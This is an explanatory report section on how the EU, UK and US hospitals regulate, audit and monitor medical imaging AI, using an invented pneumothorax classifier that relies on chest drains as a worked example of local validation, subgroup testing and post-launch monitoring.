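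South Korea has authorised M4CXR, an imaging VLM from the company Deepnoid that connects an image encoder to a language model and drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports. Deepnoid trained it on more than 10 million images and reports, and it covers at least 41 findings, according to a ZDNet Korea article by 조 (2026), *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점*. Deepnoid says the drafts score 96.6% for agreement with radiologists' reports, compared with 97.6% for radiologists themselves. Kim Sung-hyun, a radiologist who spoke at the company's own event, thought the true figure was somewhat lower and compared the model's ability to pinpoint findings with that of a second- or third-year resident. Kim also warned about invented findings, overreliance, and the lack of legal standards for missed findings. A model could easily get a high agreement score while relying on chest drains as a shortcut.

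The position in the European Union is less clear. In November, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced that its a2z-Drafter was certified to detect findings on CT scans and help draft reports. The announcement does not establish that a2z-Drafter is a VLM, because a product can also draft a report by putting a classifier's results into a template.

### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), one of two EU laws that apply to a medical imaging model, requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and works as intended. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body checks this evidence before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell the device. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated.

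The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. MDCG (2025), an expert group of national device authorities, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. That covers classes IIa, IIb and III, which include most software that informs a diagnosis. It does not cover a device that a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption, so a hospital could run its own pneumothorax model without meeting these duties.

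During negotiations over the 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, industry groups asked for a single route through the MDR. Lawmakers refused, so the AI Act and the MDR both still apply, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Lawmakers did postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, rather than because they are part of a regulated product. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the same division.

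A device already on the market in August 2028 has to meet the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. A VLM certified in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

The Act will require manufacturers to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. They will also have to tell users, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. These duties could cover a drain shortcut, but the law does not mention groups defined by treatment or scanner, so whether the shortcut is caught depends largely on what the manufacturer chooses to examine.

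The Act comes closest to addressing internal evidence in three places. First, the technical file has to describe the system's general logic. Second, users need to be able to interpret the output, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A manufacturer might offer a heat map for this purpose, despite its limits as evidence. Third, a notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters, but it must give reasons, and other reasonable checks must first have proved insufficient. That access would let an assessor run probes or ablations, though the Act does not specify what to look for.

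Changes can trigger a new assessment under either law. The AI Act exempts changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the first assessment. Other changes may count as a "substantial modification". The trade association MedTech Europe considers that term unclear, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. This uncertainty matters for corrections such as clamping one feature to zero, which alters no weights but can change thousands of answers.

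### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern AI software and other devices, with no separate tests for AI. A manufacturer must show that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Rules that took effect in June 2025 strengthened the duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR. Great Britain accepts many devices with a CE mark, so an EU assessment often determines what UK hospitals can buy.

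The AI-specific guidance is advisory. In 2021, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. They recommend that test plans consider important subgroups and "potential confounding factors", which would include the presence of a chest drain or the scanner used. The three agencies' 2024 transparency principles list a model's logic among the information to communicate, but only when it is available.

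The MHRA is also working on new rules. Its AI Airlock, launched in 2024, lets manufacturers and regulators try out, under supervision, ways of producing evidence for AI devices. One pilot project involved a Philips tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. Taking part does not authorise a device. In September 2025, the MHRA announced a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. Neither initiative created a duty to inspect a model's internals. However, the Airlock would be a suitable place to test whether such an inspection finds planted shortcuts, since a failed trial there need not affect patients.

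### Validation or explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that regulators should demand evidence that a model is accurate and reliable for a clearly defined use, but should not require an explanation of how the model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing.

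Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map may highlight the right part of a radiograph, but the doctor still has to guess which feature there the model used, and people tend to assume it was an appropriate one. Instead of relying on such explanations, they recommend testing models rigorously at the original hospital and elsewhere. They mainly criticise using explanations to guide individual patients' care, which is a different task from auditing a model before release. Oakden-Rayner had earlier led the study in which clusters of internal activations helped to expose the drain shortcut.

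The opposing argument is that no test set covers every condition a model will meet. The FDA has acknowledged part of this, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, which says retrospective tests and static benchmarks give a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical environments. Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that outside access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

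A regulator has to decide whether a device will be safe and useful for its intended patients. For a disease detector, that depends partly on

overall sensitivity = Σ *w*ᵍ × *s*ᵍ

where *w*ᵍ is the share of diseased patients in group *g* and *s*ᵍ is the model's sensitivity in that group. Suppose a pneumothorax model detects 95% of cases with a drain and 50% of those without. If 80% of the test patients with the disease have drains, the overall sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department where only 10% have drains, it would be 54.5%, assuming that sensitivity within each group stays the same.

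A regulator can calculate the second figure before the department uses the model, without looking inside it, but needs the results for both groups, not only the 86%. Validation fails here because nobody separated the groups. Internal evidence might help by suggesting which groups to separate.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because lithium acts on the patient's body, which is broadly similar from one hospital to the next, while a shortcut depends on a hospital's habits, such as how soon it inserts drains, which can change suddenly. But regulators can discover that a drug or a model works badly in some patients without understanding how it works. A trial in untreated patients would be more convincing evidence of the drain shortcut than any internal feature.

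The intended use must also match the test. In September 2026, the German company Vara obtained a CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the company's headline study had tested a different mode of use. Internal inspection could not supply the missing evidence, which concerns what happens to patients when no radiologist checks the result.

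On this evidence, approval should continue to depend on outcomes. Internal findings are more useful for deciding which outcomes to measure. The four uses proposed below build on that reasoning, and regulators currently require none of them.

### Proposal 1: hazard analysis

Device manufacturers already list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and record how they will reduce it. Internal tools could help them find candidates for that list. If an SAE feature responds to chest drains and contributes strongly to the pneumothorax score, the manufacturer would record that the model may rely on drains and so may miss an untreated pneumothorax in the emergency department, which may delay treatment. The manufacturer would then have to test for this failure with edited images or images from untreated patients, or limit the device's intended use.

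A manufacturer could keep its list of features short by choosing a layer or tool that reveals little, or by discarding features without a clear name. It may also prefer not to look for faults, since a written record of a suspected fault could be used against it in court. The file should therefore state how many features the manufacturer examined, how many it could not name, and who chose the method.

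An empty list of shortcuts would be reassuring only if the manufacturer had shown that the procedure can find them. To test this, the manufacturer could plant shortcuts in copies of the model and report how many a separate team found using the procedure. Even ten out of ten would be limited evidence, because a procedure that finds only 74% of such shortcuts would get that result about one time in 20. The test would also provide little evidence that the procedure can find kinds of cue that nobody planted, particularly scanner noise.

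### Proposal 2: choosing test subgroups

A sponsor could use internal findings to choose subgroups before fixing its test plan, though the evidence of performance would still come from patient results. For instance, if the model's activations separate images from portable and fixed X-ray machines within each diagnosis, the plan would report sensitivity and false alarms for both types of machine.

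Each extra subgroup comparison raises the number of patients needed per group. If the plan contains ten comparisons and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, *z*₁ rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the number of patients per group needed to detect a gap between 56% and 66% accuracy rises from 370 to about 627. A list of 100 suspicious features would be of little use until someone had reduced it to the few that could do the most harm.

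A sponsor could also abuse this freedom to choose by running the comparisons privately, then proposing only the subgroups in which the model does well. It would help to have the sponsor submit the full list of suspected shortcuts before anyone opens the test data, and to let the regulator add subgroups of its own. Standard comparisons by age, sex, hospital and equipment should stay in the plan even if no probe or feature points to them, because a weak internal tool could otherwise make the testing narrower than it is now.

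### Proposal 3: reviewing model updates

A change control plan could require the manufacturer to repeat selected internal tests after each update. If a classifier became much more sensitive to the drain direction, the manufacturer would have to retest it on patients with and without drains before release. For an update like MedGemma 1.5, which kept the old encoder, the manufacturer could focus the tests on the language model.

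Comparing versions is harder when the encoder changes. Retraining can move a concept to a different direction, and a new SAE will have a different dictionary, so feature 200 in one version may not match feature 200 in the next. The old probe might fail on the new activations only because the information has moved. The auditor would have to fit new probes to the same labelled images and compare the effects of the same image edits.

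A manufacturer that knows which internal measurement the regulator will check can train the model to pass and still leave the shortcut in place, as happened with Pahde and colleagues' brightness penalty. An internal result should therefore be able to trigger more testing but never excuse a manufacturer from it. The plan should also specify in advance which results trigger more testing, or the manufacturer could call any change too small to matter.

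### Proposal 4: investigating incidents

If a model misses a pneumothorax and a patient comes to harm, investigators need to know whether other patients face the same risk. Internal tools could help explain the error. Investigators could rerun the model on the same image, see which features contributed to the negative answer, and patch in internal values from similar cases that the model got right. For a report-writing VLM, they could also remove the previous report to check whether it had outweighed the image.

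Investigators can usually recompute a model's activations from the exact model version, image, prompt and text inputs, along with any settings that control randomness. A hospital would therefore need to keep these, but not the activations themselves. A log that records only the time and the answer would not be enough.

A single case can support many explanations. If ECG leads appear in 60% of a hospital's radiographs, finding an active "ECG lead" feature in a missed case is very weak evidence that the leads caused the miss. Investigators would have to compare missed and detected cases with the same diagnosis, then edit the suspected cue in images that weren't used to form the explanation. The manufacturer also benefits from an explanation that blames an unusual image or a hospital's mistake, so an independent investigator should have the same access to the model.

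Suppressing the feature that seemed responsible for a reported error might change the answer for that patient but leave the fault in place for others. Before closing the case, the regulator should ask for results from new patients in the affected group. Incident reports miss errors that nobody notices, so a lack of further reports is poor evidence that the correction worked.

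## How a hospital can use audit evidence

A regulator approves a model for an intended use, but each hospital has to decide whether the model works well enough for its own patients. The hospital first decides this when it buys the model, and has to decide again before the model goes live and whenever something important changes.

Most of the detailed guidance for hospitals comes from the United States. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary, but Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect it to affect liability because courts consult reputable organisations when deciding what care is reasonable. In 2026 the Joint Commission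 added a voluntary certification. It covers a hospital's processes, not individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

In 2026, the American College of Radiology approved a more specific document for imaging, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The college also runs ARCH-AI, which recognises radiology sites that attest that they follow its recommended practices, such as testing models locally. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. The college expects its council to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

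Neither the 2025 guidance nor the college's practice parameter asks hospitals to inspect a model's neurons or features.

### What to ask the vendor

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals ask the vendor how it tested the model for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will validate the model on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to supply summaries of their training data, results for relevant subgroups, and notes on how each new version changes those results.

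A vendor could answer all of this without mentioning chest drains. A hospital buying a pneumothorax model should therefore ask more specific questions:

- How many of the test patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and what was the sensitivity with and without one?
- Which other cues did the vendor suspect, and did it edit them in the images to see whether the answers changed?
- Has anyone inspected the model's activations, and which suspicious features did they find, including any they later dismissed?
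- For a VLM, how accurate is the model without the image, and which text will it receive in the clinic?

If the vendor can't answer the first question, the hospital has to find out from its own patients.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends contracts that give hospitals 30 days' notice of ordinary updates, the right to delay or reject them, and the vendor's help in returning to an earlier version. The audit rights in its contract checklist cover security, data handling and validation documents. A hospital that wants probes or ablations run on the model would need to negotiate a separate clause.

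### Who could inspect the model

If the weights are secret, the vendor can inspect the model most easily. It already has the model, the training data and staff who know both, and one inspection can serve every customer. But the vendor also has reasons not to inspect the model too thoroughly.

An independent auditor could work on the vendor's own computers under a confidentiality agreement, so the weights would never leave the company. Ideally, the hospitals would choose the auditor and receive the whole report, even if the vendor pays. Several hospitals could share one audit. Palmieri and colleagues question whether it makes sense for thousands of organisations to evaluate the same products separately. They point out that state agencies license physicians, so hospitals do not assess each physician's competence from scratch.

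The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a similar solution in 2024, a network of "assurance labs" that would validate AI systems and monitor their performance (Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024)). The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a private coalition with strong industry involvement would favour the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

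A hospital can do its own inspection of an open-weight model such as MedGemma. *Paying for clinical AI* cites one case of locally hosted AI in which servers cost more than $200,000 and salaries exceeded $100,000 a year. Inspecting a small model once should need much less equipment, since Visual Concept Ranking needed only one graphics card. Finding someone who can interpret the results may be harder than getting the equipment. The hospital also has to inspect the version it will use, because a vendor that fine-tunes MedGemma may add shortcuts that the public version lacks.

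Inspecting a model does not give a hospital permission to change it. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) expect hospitals to validate models locally, but warn that retraining or modifying one will almost always require the vendor's involvement and regulatory review. A hospital that finds a drain feature in an approved product should report it to the vendor instead of clamping the feature itself.

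### What a usable audit report would contain

The people who decide whether to buy a model will mostly be radiologists, managers and IT staff, who can't do much with a list of 12,000 features. They need to know which patients might be at risk and what to do next. The entries below are for an invented pneumothorax classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3.2, threshold 0.40; for a VLM, also the exact prompt and text inputs |
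| Intended use | Flag untreated pneumothorax in the emergency department |
| Search | 300 SAE features examined, 45 of them impossible to name; the same procedure found 7 of 10 planted shortcuts |
| Suspected cue | Chest drain |
| Evidence that the model relies on it | Erasing the drain changed 22 of 100 positive answers; erasing a similar area elsewhere changed 2 |
| Results in patients | Sensitivity by drain status unknown, because the vendor's test set has no drain labels |
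| Not tested | Scanner noise; children |
| Next step | Mark drains in the hospital's own test images and measure sensitivity in both groups |
| Auditor | Name, who chose and paid the auditor, and any ties to the vendor |
| Repeat the audit if | The model, threshold, scanner or annotation software changes |

The row on patient results is the most important one for the hospital. Without it, a reader might mistake the 22 changed answers for a measure of how many patients the model would miss. The test used edited images of treated patients, but the hospital mainly wants to know about untreated patients.

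### How many hospitals test locally, and what it costs

The American College of Radiology recommends setting criteria for acceptable results before a local test, tailored to the relevant groups of patients and examinations. The test images should come from a range of scanners and protocols and vary in quality. Awais and Rehman suggest that hospitals without data scientists at least assemble a representative set of local images, compare the model's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted reference, and check the results for each major scanner, protocol and care setting.

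The most recent national survey concerns predictive models built into electronic health records, such as those that estimate the risk of readmission, so its results may not apply to imaging. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these figures for US hospitals that used such models in 2024:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
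|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The figures for imaging are older and lower. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) describes a 2022 survey in which 26% of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI had tested every tool on their own patients' images. Another 18% had tested some tools, 21% had tested none, and 24% weren't sure. After launch, 23% did no monitoring. Practice has probably improved, but even a hospital that tests both accuracy and bias may not separate treated patients from untreated ones.

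Small hospitals have the most difficulty. Palmieri and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they expect these hospitals to buy finished products and trust the vendor's assurances.

Published cost figures mostly cover staff and equipment, not tests of a single imaging model. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* estimates that even a small hospital AI team could cost $500,000 a year in salaries. Checking for one known cue should cost far less. If two readers each need a minute per radiograph to mark drains, 400 radiographs would take them about 13 hours combined. Finding enough patients and confirming their diagnoses would probably take longer.

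### An invented case: 400 patients with a pneumothorax

In this invented case, the hospital wants to use the model from the audit report for triage, moving radiographs with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the emergency department's reading list. It requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, overall and in every important subgroup. In a local test on 400 patients with a pneumothorax, the model detects 324, or 81%. That appears to just meet the overall minimum, although the 95% confidence interval of 77% to 85% includes values below it.

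The audit report lists drains as a suspected cue, so radiologists mark them in the test images. They find drains in 240 patients.

| Group | Patients | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 240 | 228 | 12 | 95% (92–98%) |
| No drain | 160 | 96 | 64 | 60% (52–68%) |
| All | 400 | 324 | 76 | 81% (77–85%) |

The whole interval for untreated patients is below 80%, so the hospital should not use the model for triage. If only 10% of the emergency department's pneumothorax patients have a drain, the expected sensitivity there is 63.5%.

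The results for the two groups would determine whether the hospital should use the model, whatever the inspection had found. If the model had detected 90% of patients in both groups, with an interval of 85% to 95% for those without a drain, the hospital could have used it despite its drain features, provided that the false alarm rate was also acceptable. If sensitivity without a drain was still 60%, the hospital should have rejected the model even if the inspection had found nothing. The internal finding was useful because it led someone to mark the drains.

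Untreated pneumothoraces may also be harder to see. This makes no difference for triage, because the model misses those patients whatever the cause, but it matters to the vendor, since removing the model's reliance on drains would not help it detect a very small pneumothorax.

The model had 95% sensitivity in treated patients, but all 400 test patients had a pneumothorax, so the test did not measure false alarms. A model that relies on drains could also flag most treated patients whose lung has already re-expanded. Before limiting the model to treated patients, the hospital would have to test it on patients whose lung has re-expanded. It would also need a way to send only treated patients' images to the model, perhaps by ward.

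For a cue as well known as the chest drain, the hospital could have planned this comparison without any internal inspection.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend more frequent checks after launch for tools that inform clinical decisions than for administrative tools. The American College of Radiology recommends logging when radiologists accept, reject or override the model's output, and deciding who has the authority to take the model offline.

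The college's Assess-AI registry can do part of this work for pneumothorax and several other findings. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiology report, and the registry compares it with the AI's output (American College of Radiology, 2026). According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page, the registry also tracks imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, so it could show that a model has started to disagree with radiologists on one scanner. When ARCH-AI had 965 facilities, only four health systems were fully live in the registry.

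Agreement with reports is an imperfect measure. If the model and the radiologist both miss a small pneumothorax, the registry counts the model's answer as correct. These shared misses may become more common if radiologists come to rely on the model. Reports also don't always mention drains. A hospital worried about drains should regularly have someone mark drains in a sample of images and recheck some of the cases that both the model and the radiologist called negative.

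A hospital can also work out in advance how well a stop rule would perform. Suppose a replacement model detects 90% of untreated pneumothoraces, and the hospital reviews 20 such patients each month. If it investigates whenever the model misses five or more, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 4%. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the rule has about a 76% chance of detecting the fall in the first month. Over a year in which sensitivity stays at 90%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. The rule should therefore lead to a prompt investigation, with the model paused if necessary, before anyone withdraws it permanently.

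Restricting a model makes sense when staff can reliably keep the affected patients' images away from it, for example by excluding images from one scanner. If the model fails the patients it was bought for, or nobody can identify the affected patients in advance, the hospital should withdraw it. AuntMinnieEurope describes a Swiss imaging network, 3R, that continually evaluates its AI tools and removes those whose performance drops.

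### Changes that call for a new audit

A new audit need not repeat everything. The hospital can start with the part of the system that changed.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or scanner software | Different noise or contrast; one scanner may also serve sicker patients | Sensitivity and false alarms on images from the new equipment |
| New annotation software | Text or side markers appear, move or differ between departments | Run the same radiographs with the old and new annotations |
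| Model update | New shortcuts, or settings returned to their defaults | The four-group test, image edits and selected internal tests |
| Changed prompt | A VLM may use the image less, or respond to different cues | Image swaps and the four-group test with the new prompt |

A model might do worse on images from an existing scanner after the scanner's software is upgraded. Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* gives the example of an upgrade to a single portable X-ray unit. A registry that tracks each unit separately could reveal the drop in performance.

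Major updates from some vendors can also reset a hospital's custom settings, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which recommends checking the settings after every update. If a pneumothorax model's threshold returned to a higher default, its sensitivity would fall even though the model itself had not changed.

A hospital can test new annotations, prompts and model versions with fairly little effort by running the same images before and after the change. If 15 of 1,000 answers differ, radiologists can begin by reviewing those 15. This comparison can't find errors that both versions make, so the hospital still needs the four-group test for an important update.

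A new scanner is harder to test, because the hospital can't X-ray every patient twice and may wait months for enough untreated pneumothoraces. If it had access to the model's embeddings, it could compare those of images from the old and new scanners within days, without waiting for diagnoses. A large difference would be a good reason to have radiologists check more of the model's answers on the new scanner until the patient results are available. It would not show that the answers are wrong, and the patients may differ as well as the scanners.
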